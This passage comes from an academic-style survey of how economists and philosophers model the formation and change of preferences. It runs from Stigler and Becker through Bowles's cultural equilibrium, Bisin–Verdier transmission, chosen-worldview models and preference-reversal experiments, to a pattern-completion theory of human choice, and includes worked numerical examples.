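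But researchers should set aside a rule when the evidence it tells them to ignore becomes good. Caplan (2003), in *Stigler–Becker versus Myers–Briggs*, finds such evidence in personality psychology and argues that it answers the complaint that differences in preferences can explain anything. If a questionnaire can measure how much people enjoy risk or company before they choose a job, an economist can use the answers to predict their choices, and the predictions could turn out wrong. Her explanation is then better supported than one that infers an unmeasured stock of capital from the choices themselves. Stigler and Becker themselves wrote that they would welcome an explanation, from any discipline, of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

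The rule also produces poor forecasts if economists forget the stocks of past consumption that Becker later added to the utility function. Suppose a government bans a drug for twenty years and then lifts the ban. In Becker's model everyone has the same utility function as before, but former users' stocks have run down and many young people never built one up, so fewer people want the drug at the old price. A forecaster who assumed stable tastes and used demand figures from before the ban would make the mistake that Lucas described. She would need to know how the ban had changed what people wanted.

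## Bowles and Gintis: institutions shape what people want

Five years before Stigler and Becker published their essay, Herbert Gintis, who taught at Harvard's school of education, took nearly the opposite view. In *A Radical Analysis of Welfare Economics and Individual Development* (Gintis 1972), he argued that people's welfare depends on what they are as well as what they have, and that economic institutions affect both. An institution in this sense is a lasting set of rules for who deals with whom and on what terms, such as a market, a firm or a school. Gintis proposed that economists treat preferences as endogenous, meaning that the policies and institutions economists study can change what people want.

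Gintis accepted that parents, teachers and advertisers try to influence what people want, but he thought another influence was more pervasive and harder to see. According to Bowles (2023), in *Herbert Gintis and the societal origins of preferences*, people develop their tastes through the activities open to them, so someone who can't afford concerts or recordings doesn't develop a taste for classical music. Stigler and Becker, who held their music listener's utility function fixed, could use it to work out what cheaper concerts would be worth to him. On Gintis's view, high ticket prices make people indifferent to concerts, so their indifference is poor evidence that they would get little from going.

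He made the same argument about work. Wages draw people into particular jobs, and the jobs then affect what sort of people they become. A brutalising job therefore harms the worker's development as well as being unpleasant at the time. The review article *Herb Gintis on economics and welfare, political economy, and evolution* (2025) places this at the centre of Gintis's case against the standard proof that perfect competition maximises welfare, because the proof measures welfare by preferences that the economy has helped to form. He was modest about the evidence, writing that "we cannot hope to know, given the present state of social sciences", how other institutions would affect people. Becker later called Gintis's work pioneering but ideologically slanted.

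By 1998 Bowles had gathered evidence from psychology, anthropology, history and experimental economics. He argued that economists who treat preferences as fixed will sometimes mispredict a policy's effects and misjudge its merits. Suppose a government merges small farms into large estates, where foremen direct hired labourers. An economist surveys the farmers beforehand and finds that most like working without a boss, so she forecasts that many will leave to start their own businesses. If ten years of taking orders makes people less fond of independence, her forecast will be too high. Her judgment of the reform's merits will also be unreliable, because she based it on tastes that the reform was going to change.

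### Reasons for behaviour, and a test of whether they have changed

Bowles defines preferences as "reasons for behavior", meaning the attributes of a person that, together with her beliefs and capacities, account for what she does. They include tastes, values, moral commitments, habits, addictions and the way she interprets a situation. This broad definition is useful because tastes alone may not explain behaviour. An economist explaining why a woman never buys pork, for example, may need to mention her religion, whether or not she likes the flavour.

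A definition this broad makes it easy to mistake changed behaviour for changed preferences. People behave differently in a new institution partly because it offers new rewards and penalties, which can affect behaviour without changing what people want. Bowles therefore counts a preference as changed only if it helps explain what people do in situations unlike the one that produced it. A call-centre worker who is patient with customers while her supervisor listens in may only be protecting her job. If she also becomes more patient with her children, the job has probably changed her preferences too.

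Studies of work give fairly clear evidence that jobs shape what people value. The sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues surveyed male employees in Japan, the United States and Poland. Men who used their own judgement at work also valued self-direction more in their leisure and in bringing up their children. Independent men may simply choose jobs that allow independence, so in related studies Kohn's group followed people over time to estimate the influence in both directions. They found that job and personality each affected the other. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when firms were redesigning jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, while those with more active jobs became more active. The pattern was statistically significant in eight of the nine groups he examined.

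Employers can't reward workers for going to political meetings in their free time, so the new incentives at work don't explain the change outside it. Karasek showed that the effect spreads from work to leisure. But he didn't show that it lasts after people leave the job, because these workers still held the redesigned jobs when he measured their leisure. Bowles says of this kind of evidence in general that researchers don't know how persistent such traits are after people leave the environment that produced them.

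Market framing is a doubtful case. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the second player can't refuse. Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues ran two versions of both games. In one, they picked the proposer at random and told the pair to divide $10. In the other, people won the proposer's role by doing well in a trivia quiz, and the instructions described the division as an exchange. Proposers offered significantly less in the market-like version, although the sums and the rules were the same.

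Alvin Roth and his colleagues ran bargaining and market experiments in four countries, drawing participants for both from the same pool within each country. In the market experiments one side soon took nearly everything, while in the bargaining games proposers offered far more than a self-interested player would. The most natural reading is that people have both selfish and fair-minded motives all along and that a market brings out the selfish ones, so the results do not show that markets make people selfish. A preference is situation-dependent in this sense when a situation brings out one of several motives a person already has, without changing the person. Proposers were most generous in the United States and the former Yugoslavia, which Bowles describes as apparently the most and the least market-like of the four societies.

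Framing could eventually change preferences. People who keep making selfish choices in markets might form a habit of it, or adjust their values to fit what they do. Bowles considers this possible but writes that he is "aware of no evidence to this effect". By his own test, the framing experiments show only a change in behaviour.

The test separates preferences from incentives, but not tastes from beliefs. Anna, who gave up coffee after her doctor's warning, will refuse it at home, at work and abroad. Her new behaviour carries over to new situations, yet her tastes haven't changed. Similarly, Karasek's workers may have concluded from their jobs that taking the initiative achieves nothing. Bowles counts a person's sense of her own efficacy as a preference, but it is at least partly a belief about what will happen if she tries. The distinction hardly matters under his broad definition, but it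 matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether institutions change what people want or only what they expect.

### Five channels

Bowles identifies five ways institutions may affect preferences. He admits that few rest on "empirical evidence that will convince a confirmed skeptic", though he thinks most are plausible and fit a substantial body of evidence.

Framing also happens outside experiments. In Rwanda, custom obliges families to share land they inherited with relatives who have too little, but this doesn't apply to land they bought. Markets also encourage people to compare things they once kept apart. The Tiv of Nigeria used to exchange household goods, prestige goods and rights over women in three separate spheres, and considered it morally doubtful to trade one kind for another. They used brass rods as money for prestige goods, but would buy food with them only in desperation.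 When general-purpose money arrived, everything had a price in the same unit, and the separation broke down.

Paying people for an activity they already enjoy may make them enjoy it less for its own sake. Bowles attributes this to people's desire to feel competent and in control of their own actions. Close supervision and strict deadlines seem to have a similar effect, so he does not treat it as an argument against markets in particular. The wide choice that markets offer may even strengthen people's sense of control.

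In Bowles's account of norms, "nice" traits are ways of behaving that benefit the people one deals with, such as keeping promises when nobody can enforce them. These traits spread if people meet repeatedly and can punish cheats, if they can easily find out how someone has behaved before, if cooperative people tend to meet one another, or if groups with many cooperators outcompete the rest. An idealised market undermines all these conditions because its contacts are brief and anonymous and anybody can join or leave. Real markets vary in how impersonal they are. In Thailand, buyers can check the quality of rice on the spot, so they trade it impersonally, but nobody can judge raw rubber at the point of sale, so rubber traders deal with people they trust.

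This third channel is easy to confuse with a change in incentives. In the central highlands of Peru, villagers once had to work on their community's roads and irrigation. As labour markets grew in the early twentieth century, many men left for distant mines and sent cash instead. Eventually the village could not enforce even the payments, and the practice declined. These changes may have weakened the villagers' sense of duty, but people who had only ever feared the penalty would also have stopped contributing.

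The tasks people do can influence their values even when no one intends this. Paul Breer and Edwin Locke had volunteers work on different sets of tasks for less than four hours, without mentioning family or way of life, and found changes in their attitudes to apparently unrelated subjects, including abstract values about the individual and society. Bowles suspects that a modern economy has opposing effects on people. Shoppers may learn that their choices matter because they can take their business elsewhere, while employees may learn the opposite because they hand over authority to a boss. The political scientist Robert Lane had already proposed the effect on shoppers, and Bowles knew of no evidence for or against it.

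Institutions can also change how children acquire their values. A study of 79 mostly non-literate societies found that how people made a living predicted with considerable accuracy whether parents stressed compliance or assertion. Hunters and gatherers tended to encourage independence in their children, and stratified farming societies obedience. Universal schooling went further by having children taught by people from outside the family and often outside the community.

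Bowles and Gintis had used schools to test their ideas in *Schooling in Capitalist America* (1976). They argued that relations in the classroom resemble relations at work, so pupils acquire the traits employers want. Their main evidence on personality came from two studies. Richard Edwards found that supervisors rated workers highly if their colleagues considered them dependable and punctual, and poorly if their colleagues considered them creative or independent. Peter Meyer found almost exactly the same pattern in high-school students' grades, after controlling for test scores. In his 2023 memoir Bowles calls Edwards's result "a stunning confirmation" of Gintis's principle. His 1998 assessment was more cautious and better supported. He said then that the studies were not a satisfactory basis for generalisation, and that nobody knew whether schools produce the traits they reward. Teachers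 may just be giving good marks to pupils who were already punctual.

### Cultural equilibrium

The five channels don't explain how an influence on individuals changes a whole population. Bowles explains this with a model of two competing traits, x and y. Suppose people meet in pairs over food worth 4 units. Those with trait x share, and those with trait y grab. Two sharers get 2 each. A grabber who meets a sharer gets 2.9 and leaves the sharer 1.1. Two grabbers get nothing, because they fight until the food is worthless.

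Let p be the proportion of the population who share. If people meet at random, the average payoffs to the two traits are

b_x = 2p + 1.1(1 − p) and b_y = 2.9p, so b_y − b_x = 2p − 1.1.

Grabbing pays better when most people share, because grabbers find plenty of victims, and worse when most people grab.

People tend to copy traits that pay. But they also copy whatever is common, which can be sensible when it is costly to find out what works. An anthropological study that Bowles cites illustrates the pull of numbers. Herders generally value independence more than farmers do, but farmers who lived in a mainly herding tribe valued it almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes. To combine the two influences, Bowles writes the number of copies that each bearer of a trait leaves in the next period as

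r_x = 1 + ασ(p − k) + (1 − α)(b_x − b_y)

r_y = 1 + ασ(k − p) + (1 − α)(b_y − b_x).

Here σ is the strength of the pull towards the common trait, and k is the proportion of x at which this pull favours neither trait. The degree of conformism, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of numbers as against payoffs. The population stops changing when r_x = r_y. Setting the two expressions equal, collecting terms and dividing by 2(1 − α) gives the condition for a cultural equilibrium:

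ασ(p − k) ÷ (1 − α) = b_y − b_x.

The left side is the advantage x gets from being common, and the right side is its disadvantage in payoffs. With σ = 1, k = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the condition becomes p − 0.5 = 2p − 1.1, so p = 0.6. Sharers then earn 1.64 and grabbers 1.74. Sharing survives at 60 per cent of the population despite its lower payoff because people also copy it for being common.

This equilibrium is stable. If the proportion of sharers rises to 0.7, the payoff gap grows to 0.3 while the conformist pull toward sharing grows only to 0.2, so sharing declines again. Without conformism (α = 0), the two traits must have equal payoffs at equilibrium, which happens at p = 0.55.

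Stronger conformism can remove the stable mixture. With α = 0.75, the condition is 3(p − 0.5) = 2p − 1.1, which gives p = 0.4, but this is now a tipping point. A population that starts just above 40 per cent sharers ends up all sharers, and one that starts just below ends up all grabbers. Two villages with the same payoffs and learning rules could therefore end up with opposite customs because of a small difference in their past.

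An institution can move the equilibrium by changing who meets whom, what each trait earns or how people learn. Bowles represents who meets whom with δ, the extent to which people meet their own kind, so a sharer meets another sharer with probability δ + (1 − δ)p. The table starts from the first example and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Equilibrium condition | Proportion who share | How much less sharing pays |
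|---|---|---|---|
| None | p − 0.5 = 2p − 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Pairing: people meet their own kind slightly more often (δ = 0.05) | p − 0.5 = 1.9p − 1.145 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Payoffs: a new rule costs each sharer 0.1 | p − 0.5 = 2p − 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Transmission: schools favour sharers as teachers (k = 0.4) | p − 0.4 = 2p − 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If a village where neighbours mostly trade with one another opens up to strangers, δ might fall from 0.05 to 0. Sharing then drops from 72 to 60 per cent, even though nobody has urged people to be selfish or changed the reward for any particular encounter. Conformism also magnifies the effects of a policy. The rule that reduces sharers' payoff by 0.1 lowers their proportion by ten percentage points here, but would lower it by only five if α were zero.

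The schools in the last row spread a trait that leaves the people who have it worse off than their neighbours. Economists who assume that only profitable behaviour survives would miss this possibility. But the model doesn't show whether real people have such traits, because it assumes that a sharer keeps sharing with whomever she meets, which is what Bowles's test requires researchers to establish.

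### Parents who choose how hard to try

The people in Bowles's model copy one another by a fixed rule. Bisin and Verdier, whose models are now among the most widely used in this field, gave parents a decision to make. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, assume two traits, a and b, and families with one parent and one child. A parent succeeds in passing on her own trait with probability d, which depends on how much effort she makes. If she fails, the child copies somebody at random. When a proportion q of the population has trait a, the child of an a-parent therefore acquires it with probability d_a + (1 − d_a)q. From one generation to the next, the proportion changes by

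q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b),

so a trait spreads when the parents who have it succeed more often.

Parents make an effort because they care about their children but judge them by their own standards, which Bisin and Verdier call imperfect empathy. A devout mother knows that her secular son will enjoy his Sundays, but she still thinks he is wasting them. Let ΔV be how much better she would consider his life if he shared her trait, and suppose that effort costs her d²/2. She then does best to choose

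d = (1 − proportion of people with her trait) × ΔV.

Parents in a minority try harder to pass on their trait, because their children are unlikely to pick it up elsewhere. Suppose ΔV is 0.6 for a-parents and 0.4 for b-parents, and a fifth of the population has trait a. Then d_a = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and d_b = 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the share with trait a rises from 20 to about 26 per cent in one generation. It stops rising at 60 per cent, where both groups choose 0.24. This explains how mixed populations can last, whereas in simple evolutionary models the trait whose carriers have more surviving offspring takes over.

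The result depends on how family and society interact. If parents succeed only when the neighbours reinforce what they teach, members of a small minority may give up, and the whole population can converge on one trait. The result also depends on imperfect empathy. In a second paper, Bisin and Verdier (2001) credit Stigler and Becker with the idea of parents who judge a child's life by the child's own preferences. They show that such parenting produces the uniform preferences across the population that Stigler and Becker had assumed.

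Bisin and Verdier also argue that parents waste effort. At 60 per cent, the two groups' efforts cancel out, so both could stop trying without changing the mix. Stopping would save everyone effort, but the argument leaves out what each parent was trying to achieve. In the example, an a-parent's chance of having an a-child would fall from about 70 to 60 per cent, and by her own standards she would lose twice as much as she saved.

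### When institutions respond to culture

In *A cultural-institutional market failure*, Bowles (2011) models preferences as also shaping institutions, which this section has so far treated as fixed. He assumes that people become less public-spirited as markets expand, and that people who can't rely on each other's public spirit make more use of markets. The two effects lead to an equilibrium in which neither markets nor motives change any further.

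To favour markets, Bowles assumes that at that point people already use them to the extent that maximises total income, given how public-spirited they are. Even then, he argues, a government could raise income by restricting markets a little. A very small restriction barely lowers income directly, just as a small step from the top of a hill barely lowers one's height. But it makes people slightly more public-spirited, which raises income because they spend less on guarding against each other. Individuals don't consider this benefit when choosing whether to buy from a stranger or make an arrangement with a friend.

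The argument for restricting markets holds if markets make people less public-spirited. Bowles points out that people might instead only take a market setting as a sign that selfishness is acceptable there. Their preferences would then be merely "state dependent", which this report calls situation-dependent. Bowles models the stronger possibility, in which people's values change. The framing experiments support only the weaker possibility, so the argument needs other evidence.

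Acemoglu and Robinson (2025), in *Culture, Institutions, and Social Equilibria*, also treat culture and institutions as influencing each other, but they object that most economic models make culture change too slowly. If an upheaval raises ΔV for b-parents from 0.4 to 0.9 in the example above, the proportion with trait a will eventually fall from 60 to 40 per cent, but after one generation it will only have reached 53 per cent. A shock of any size changes how fast the proportion moves but never makes it jump. They contrast this with American attitudes to gay marriage, which were transformed within a decade.

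In Acemoglu and Robinson's alternative, a culture set consists of attributes, such as ideas of virtue, hierarchy and obedience, and the possible connections between them. The connections that prevail at a given time form a cultural configuration. If people connect virtue with hierarchy, they consider rulers virtuous by default and feel obliged to obey them. If they drop that connection but still think that virtue deserves obedience, they can demand that a ruler show virtue or step down. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain how Taiwan built a democracy while keeping Confucian ideas that others had considered inherently autocratic. They argue that seventeenth-century English writers similarly used biblical and traditional ideas that had supported the divine right of kings to argue for popular sovereignty.

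Some cultures allow more rearrangement than others. Four attributes have six possible connections between them, and so 2⁶ = 64 configurations. But if two attributes are "entangled", any other attribute connected to one must also be connected to the other, which leaves at most 16. Acemoglu and Robinson use the Indian caste system as their example, because ideas about purity, ritual and occupation are all tied to a person's place in the hierarchy.

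The framework makes sudden change possible, but that change need not involve new tastes. Acemoglu and Robinson define culture broadly enough to include beliefs, obligations and justifications. An Englishman who turned against James II might have wanted the same things as before and found a better argument for them. The framework also risks explaining too much. After a country has become democratic, a historian can always conclude that its culture set allowed the necessary connections. To make a prediction, she would have to identify the possible connections before anybody had made them.

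### What the models still take as given

In their review of the field, Bisin and Verdier (2023) report that over the past two decades economists have worked intensively on modelling how preferences form. These models still rest on fixed assumptions. Bowles's 1998 model takes as given the two traits, the payoffs and the rule by which people copy each other. Bisin and Verdier take as given the available traits, the cost of influencing a child and how attached parents are to their own ways. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the culture set as unchanging, though they acknowledge in a footnote that it could gain or lose attributes. Even in *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* (2002), where people's attitudes to risk depend on the risks that markets expose them to, something has to determine how a given exposure affects a person.

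Becker's later work has the same structure, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how people acquire their wants. Becker's consumers plan for how today's choices will change them, whereas Bowles thinks people usually pick up preferences as they pick up an accent, from those around them and often without noticing. Studies can provide evidence on this difference, as the cigarette-tax studies did.

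Lucas's warning also applies to the new assumptions. If compulsory schooling changes whom children imitate and how readily, an economist can't predict the effects of schooling from how villagers imitated each other before it was introduced.

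## Preferences that are chosen, or assembled when a choice arises

Neither Becker's nor Bowles's account of how people acquire their wants quite fits a woman who decides to stop caring about her career, or a man who has no idea what a bottle of wine is worth to him until somebody asks.

### Choosing a worldview

*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models people who choose the worldview through which they judge their experiences. A worldview gives every action a rating, and a person who holds a mixture of worldviews rates each action by a weighted average. In each period she takes the action that her present worldview rates highest and chooses, without penalty, the worldview she will hold in the next period. She can't bind her later selves, who will act on whatever worldview they then hold.

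She therefore has two ways to judge a future action, by the worldview she will hold when she takes it and by the one she holds now. The model combines them:

value of a future action = (1 − λ) × its rating under the future worldview + λ × its rating under the present one.

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. Someone with a low λ has what Bernheim and colleagues call high mindset flexibility, since she gives most weight to how she will feel after she has changed.

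Suppose Marta is an ambitious lawyer who chooses each year between a demanding job and an easy one. She could become contented instead of ambitious.

| Worldview | Demanding job | Easy job |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 6 | 2 |
| Contentment, first case | 1 | 8 |
| Contentment, second case | 7 | 8 |

In the first case, if she stays ambitious she will take the demanding job and rate it 6. If she converts, she will take the easy job and rate it 8, though she now rates it only 2. With λ = 0.3, converting is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 a year, so she converts at once. With λ = 0.5, it is worth only 5, so she stays ambitious for life.

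In the second case contentment would make her happier in either job. If she keeps one-fifth of her ambition, she will rate both jobs 6.8 and can go on taking the demanding one. With λ = 0.3, her present self values that arrangement at 0.7 × 6.8 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.56 a year, which beats both full conversion (6.2) and no change (6). But a year later she judges by her new, mixed preferences and values full conversion at 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6.8 = 7.64, so she gives up the rest of her ambition and takes the easy job. Marta foresaw this when she was still fully ambitious, and would have kept the last fifth if she could. Bernheim and colleagues prove that people change in such steps whenever one of two worldviews would make them happier with either action but the two worldviews favor different actions. In Marta's case a single intermediate step is enough if she discounts the future by 10 per cent a year.

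Bernheim and colleagues also conjectured that people with low flexibility end up with a pure worldview, not a mixture. Liu (2026), in *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences*, refutes this with an example that has three actions. Imagine a man who is half religious and half secular, and who can spend Sunday at church, at the office or at home. Under the religious outlook, church is worth 1 and the office −3. Under the secular outlook, these values are reversed. Staying at home is worth 0 under both. He therefore values church and the office at −1 each, and stays at home. If he became wholly religious, he would value church at 1. Giving that new valuation a weight of 1 − λ and his current one a weight of λ, the combined value of becoming religious and going to church is (1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ. This is negative when λ is above one half, so he stays at home and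 keeps his mixed outlook permanently. He would also have kept a wholly religious or wholly secular outlook if he had started with one.

People stay undecided more easily when they have more outlooks to choose from. If the man is torn equally between three outlooks with the same ratings, he stays at home whenever λ is above 3/8. But this permanent indecision depends on an exact tie. Liu proves that if, for each action people might take, one outlook rates it higher than all the others do, people eventually settle on a single outlook in every equilibrium. If the secular outlook rates a Sunday at home very slightly higher than the religious one does, the man will eventually settle on one of them.

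The final outcome may take a long time to arrive. Suppose there are two outlooks, λ = 0.75, the discount factor is 0.9, and every rating shifts by at most 0.001. By Liu's bound, the chance that he does anything but stay at home in the next ten periods is then about 10 per cent or less. An economist with ten years of data could not tell a permanent compromise from one that will eventually collapse.

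### What the chooser holds fixed

Marta changes what she wants from a job, but the standard she uses to do so is fixed. The model takes as given how highly each job rates under each worldview, how flexible she is and how much she discounts the future. Bernheim and colleagues also consider a version in which she chooses her flexibility along with her worldview, but the ratings are still fixed.

These ratings have to carry more information than ordinary utilities do. The zero point of the utility scale is arbitrary in Savage's theory, but Liu points out that it isn't here, because Marta compares her satisfaction under one worldview with her satisfaction under another. If we add 3 to both of the ambitious ratings in the first case, they become 9 and 5. The ambitious Marta still takes the demanding job and the contented Marta still takes the easy one. But with λ = 0.3, converting is now worth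 only 7.1, against 9 for staying as she is, so she never converts. We therefore can't tell which numbers are right from the job she chooses under each worldview. Her refusal to convert is some evidence for the higher ratings, but an inflexible Marta with the original numbers would refuse as well.

A different approach infers the standard from the changes. Liu cites 2023 work by Boissonnet and colleagues, who give conditions under which changes in what a person cares about look like the maximisation of a "meta-preference", a ranking of preferences. If her changes meet those conditions, they can again be explained by a fixed preference, one level up. Economists could also ask people directly. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* suggests collecting information on whether people identify with their preferences, or with a change in them. Their answers would be evidence about the higher standard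 that doesn't come from the choices it is meant to explain.

The theory still has content. Stigler and Becker claim that everyone wants the same things, which is quite different from claiming that Marta can say which of two lives she would find better. But Knight's objection applies to the second claim too, because someone who is still looking for better wants has no set of ratings to consult.

### Reasons that come to the fore

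Marta decides to change, whereas the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List describe people whose preferences change without any decision. *Where do preferences come from?!* (Dietrich and List 2010) derives a person's ranking of options from the options' "motivationally salient" properties, meaning the ones that currently move her. The derivation also uses what Dietrich and List (2009) call a weighing relation, which ranks the possible combinations of properties.

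Suppose Tom can have a burger, a cheese pie or lentil soup for lunch. The burger and the pie are tasty, and the pie and the soup are meat-free. His weighing relation ranks "tasty and meat-free" first, then "meat-free", then "tasty", then neither. At first he cares only about taste, so he likes the burger and the pie equally and ranks the soup last. Then he drives past a slaughterhouse and starts to care about whether his food is meat-free as well. He now ranks the pie first, the soup second and the burger last.

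Tom knew all along that burgers contain beef, so he has not learned anything about his lunch. *A model of non-informational preference change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) offers an alternative to the standard view that people's fundamental preferences are fixed and that they re-rank options only because they have received information. Tom's taste in lunches has changed but his weighing relation has not, so this theory also holds something fixed.

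The philosopher Schwarz compares the theory with multi-attribute utility theory, a standard approach that also ranks options by combinations of properties. Unlike that approach, the theory lets the set of relevant properties vary with the context. How much this addition predicts depends on how freely an economist may use it. With two properties, there are four sets of properties that might move Tom, so he can have only four of the thirteen logically possible rankings of the three lunches, counting ties. None of the four puts the burger alone in first place. If he starts to prefer the burger to the pie, his weighing relation has changed or the economist has overlooked a property. An economist who may invent the missing property after the event can explain anything, which was Jacobs's complaint about explanations based on stable tastes.

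*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) adds properties that an option has only by comparison with its surroundings. A guest may take a biscuit from a full plate but leave the same biscuit when it is the last one. He wants to be polite in both cases, but taking the biscuit is impolite only when it is the last. His behaviour is therefore not evidence of a new preference, whereas Tom's may be. If Tom forgets the slaughterhouse as soon as he gets to work, he has a situation-dependent preference in the sense used for the market experiments, but if he avoids beef for years, the experience has changed him. The theory describes both of Tom's possible responses in the same way, so only evidence about how long the new reason lasts can distinguish them.

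### Preferences constructed on the spot

Psychologists have gone further and questioned whether people have a ranking before they are asked for one. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, introduces the idea with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second as they are, and the third thinks "they ain't nothing till I call them".

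The best-known evidence comes from Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who first published experiments on the question in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. In a version they later ran at a Las Vegas casino, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. People first chose between the bets, then put a price on each.

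If a person has one ranking of two bets, she should put the higher price on the one she chose. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Slovic and Lichtenstein argued that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and adjust downwards too little, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the chance of winning.

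David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the participants had been careless or had too little at stake. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with real payments and controls for several economic explanations, and the reversals persisted. Dietrich and List's theory could accommodate them if the prize is salient when people price the bets and the odds are salient when they choose between them. But then changing the wording of the question is enough to change a person's ranking, and an economist who wants to know which bet that person prefers has two answers and no obvious reason to favour either.

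In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that an irrelevant number could have a similar influence. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student wrote down the last two digits of her social security number as a price in dollars, said whether she would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most she would pay. Students with numbers above the median offered 57 to 107 per cent more than the others. The 20 per cent of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the 20 per cent with the lowest offered $16.

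Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an average one. Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness" because the students' valuations were sensible relative to one another, but their general level was arbitrary. This is awkward for Samuelson's method, which tests whether a person's choices are consistent. A student anchored at $80 and one anchored at $10 could both pass that test even though their valuations differed for no reason that either would endorse.

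The size of the effect is uncertain. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak anchoring in a 2012 study of how people value goods and gambles. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of Ariely's experiments, which asked people how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. They found a much smaller effect, which they could not distinguish from chance. These results make it less likely that arbitrary numbers determine what people pay in ordinary shops, but they do not address the preference reversals.

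### Preferences discovered through practice

Plott interpreted such experiments differently. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, the hypothesis that people have stable preferences but need practice and incentives to find out what those preferences imply. In his account, people new to a task start by acting on impulse. With repetition and feedback their choices become more systematic, and later they also take account of how others will behave. On this view, Lichtenstein and Slovic had observed people at the first of these stages.

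Market experiments provide some support for the view that practice reveals stable preferences. In experiments published in 1996, James Cox and Grether had people price bets in repeated auctions, and the usual pattern of preference reversals largely disappeared over the rounds. But practice might create a stable valuation as easily as it reveals one. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that bidders in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the previous round's closing price. A bidder who does that will eventually settle on a value she has taken from the market.

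Plott's hypothesis therefore needs a stronger test than checking whether people become consistent. Suppose experimenters anchor one group high and another low, then give both the same practice in separate markets. The groups' valuations should converge if people are discovering what they wanted all along, but each group may become consistent at a different level if people are constructing their valuations. Ariely and his colleagues ran a similar test with their noises, and the groups with different starting anchors stayed apart over nine trials. However, nine short trials may not be the kind of practice Plott had in mind, and the later replication weakens the result.

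Shoppers have had much more practice. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used supermarket records for 1,055 people in southern China who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months. The same people then made 22 decisions in an experiment, each time dividing 100 tokens between two accounts, one of which would be picked at random to pay out. For each setting, the researchers measured how closely a single utility function could account for a person's choices. The two scores were uncorrelated, and the supermarket choices were more random than the experimental ones.

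This counts against the idea that practice makes people consistent choosers in general, although participants did become more consistent over the rounds of the experiment, as Plott would expect. The result is weaker evidence against stable tastes in food, because discounts, the season and the time of day all affected consistency in the supermarket, and none of these need alter a shopper's tastes.

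### People as completers of patterns

The most radical of these theories does not take a utility function as an input. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, based mainly at Google DeepMind, models a person as an actor playing herself. The actor's mind contains something like a large language model, a network that has learned from a culture's text and behaviour to predict what comes next. To decide what to do, she takes in the situation, retrieves relevant memories, and asks what a person like her does in a situation like this. She does what the network predicts and adds the episode to her memory.

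In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, and the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. If the second object is a plate, she doesn't need a memory to keep her from eating it, because the network has already learned what plates are for.

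Leibo and colleagues accept that people respond to incentives and that someone can learn to list her options, work out the consequences of each and choose the one with the highest expected value. But they regard this procedure as a norm that some communities teach and enforce, as when economists reject a paper that violates the axioms of expected utility. They think preferences are socially shaped too. A woman who sees herself as someone who likes rock music has inferred this from her past and her friends, and with different friends she might have reached a different conclusion.

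Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory can explain whatever utility theories explain, and that it should be preferred because it is simpler. Utility theories have to assume that people maximise something and then specify what, whereas pattern completion is a single mechanism. But this comparison leaves out most of what the mechanism contains. A network trained on a culture's writings has absorbed a vast record of what people want and do in different circumstances. The modeller no longer writes down a utility function, but she chooses the training data, the memories and the question the actor asks. In the example, somebody still had to tell the model that Alice likes apples. Leibo and colleagues also leave open exactly how experience should alter the network, which is what a theory of changing preferences most needs to specify.

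Equal explanatory power also means little for a theory this flexible. Under it, people who buy less when the price rises have learned the economist's procedure, and people who don't are following another norm. The theory can predict which will happen only after someone has specified the network and its memories. Leibo and colleagues offer more specific conjectures, for example that groups tend to keep established norms and that newcomers adopt them, but Bowles's model of conformist copying already implies much the same. Leibo and colleagues also cite a study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, experts who did not understand some of the trade-offs in their own designs and often explained a choice by saying that it was the Hadza way. That fits pattern completion well, but a hunter who would lose a lot by experimenting with bows would also do well to copy his elders. A better test would reduce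 that loss and see whether he begins to try new designs.

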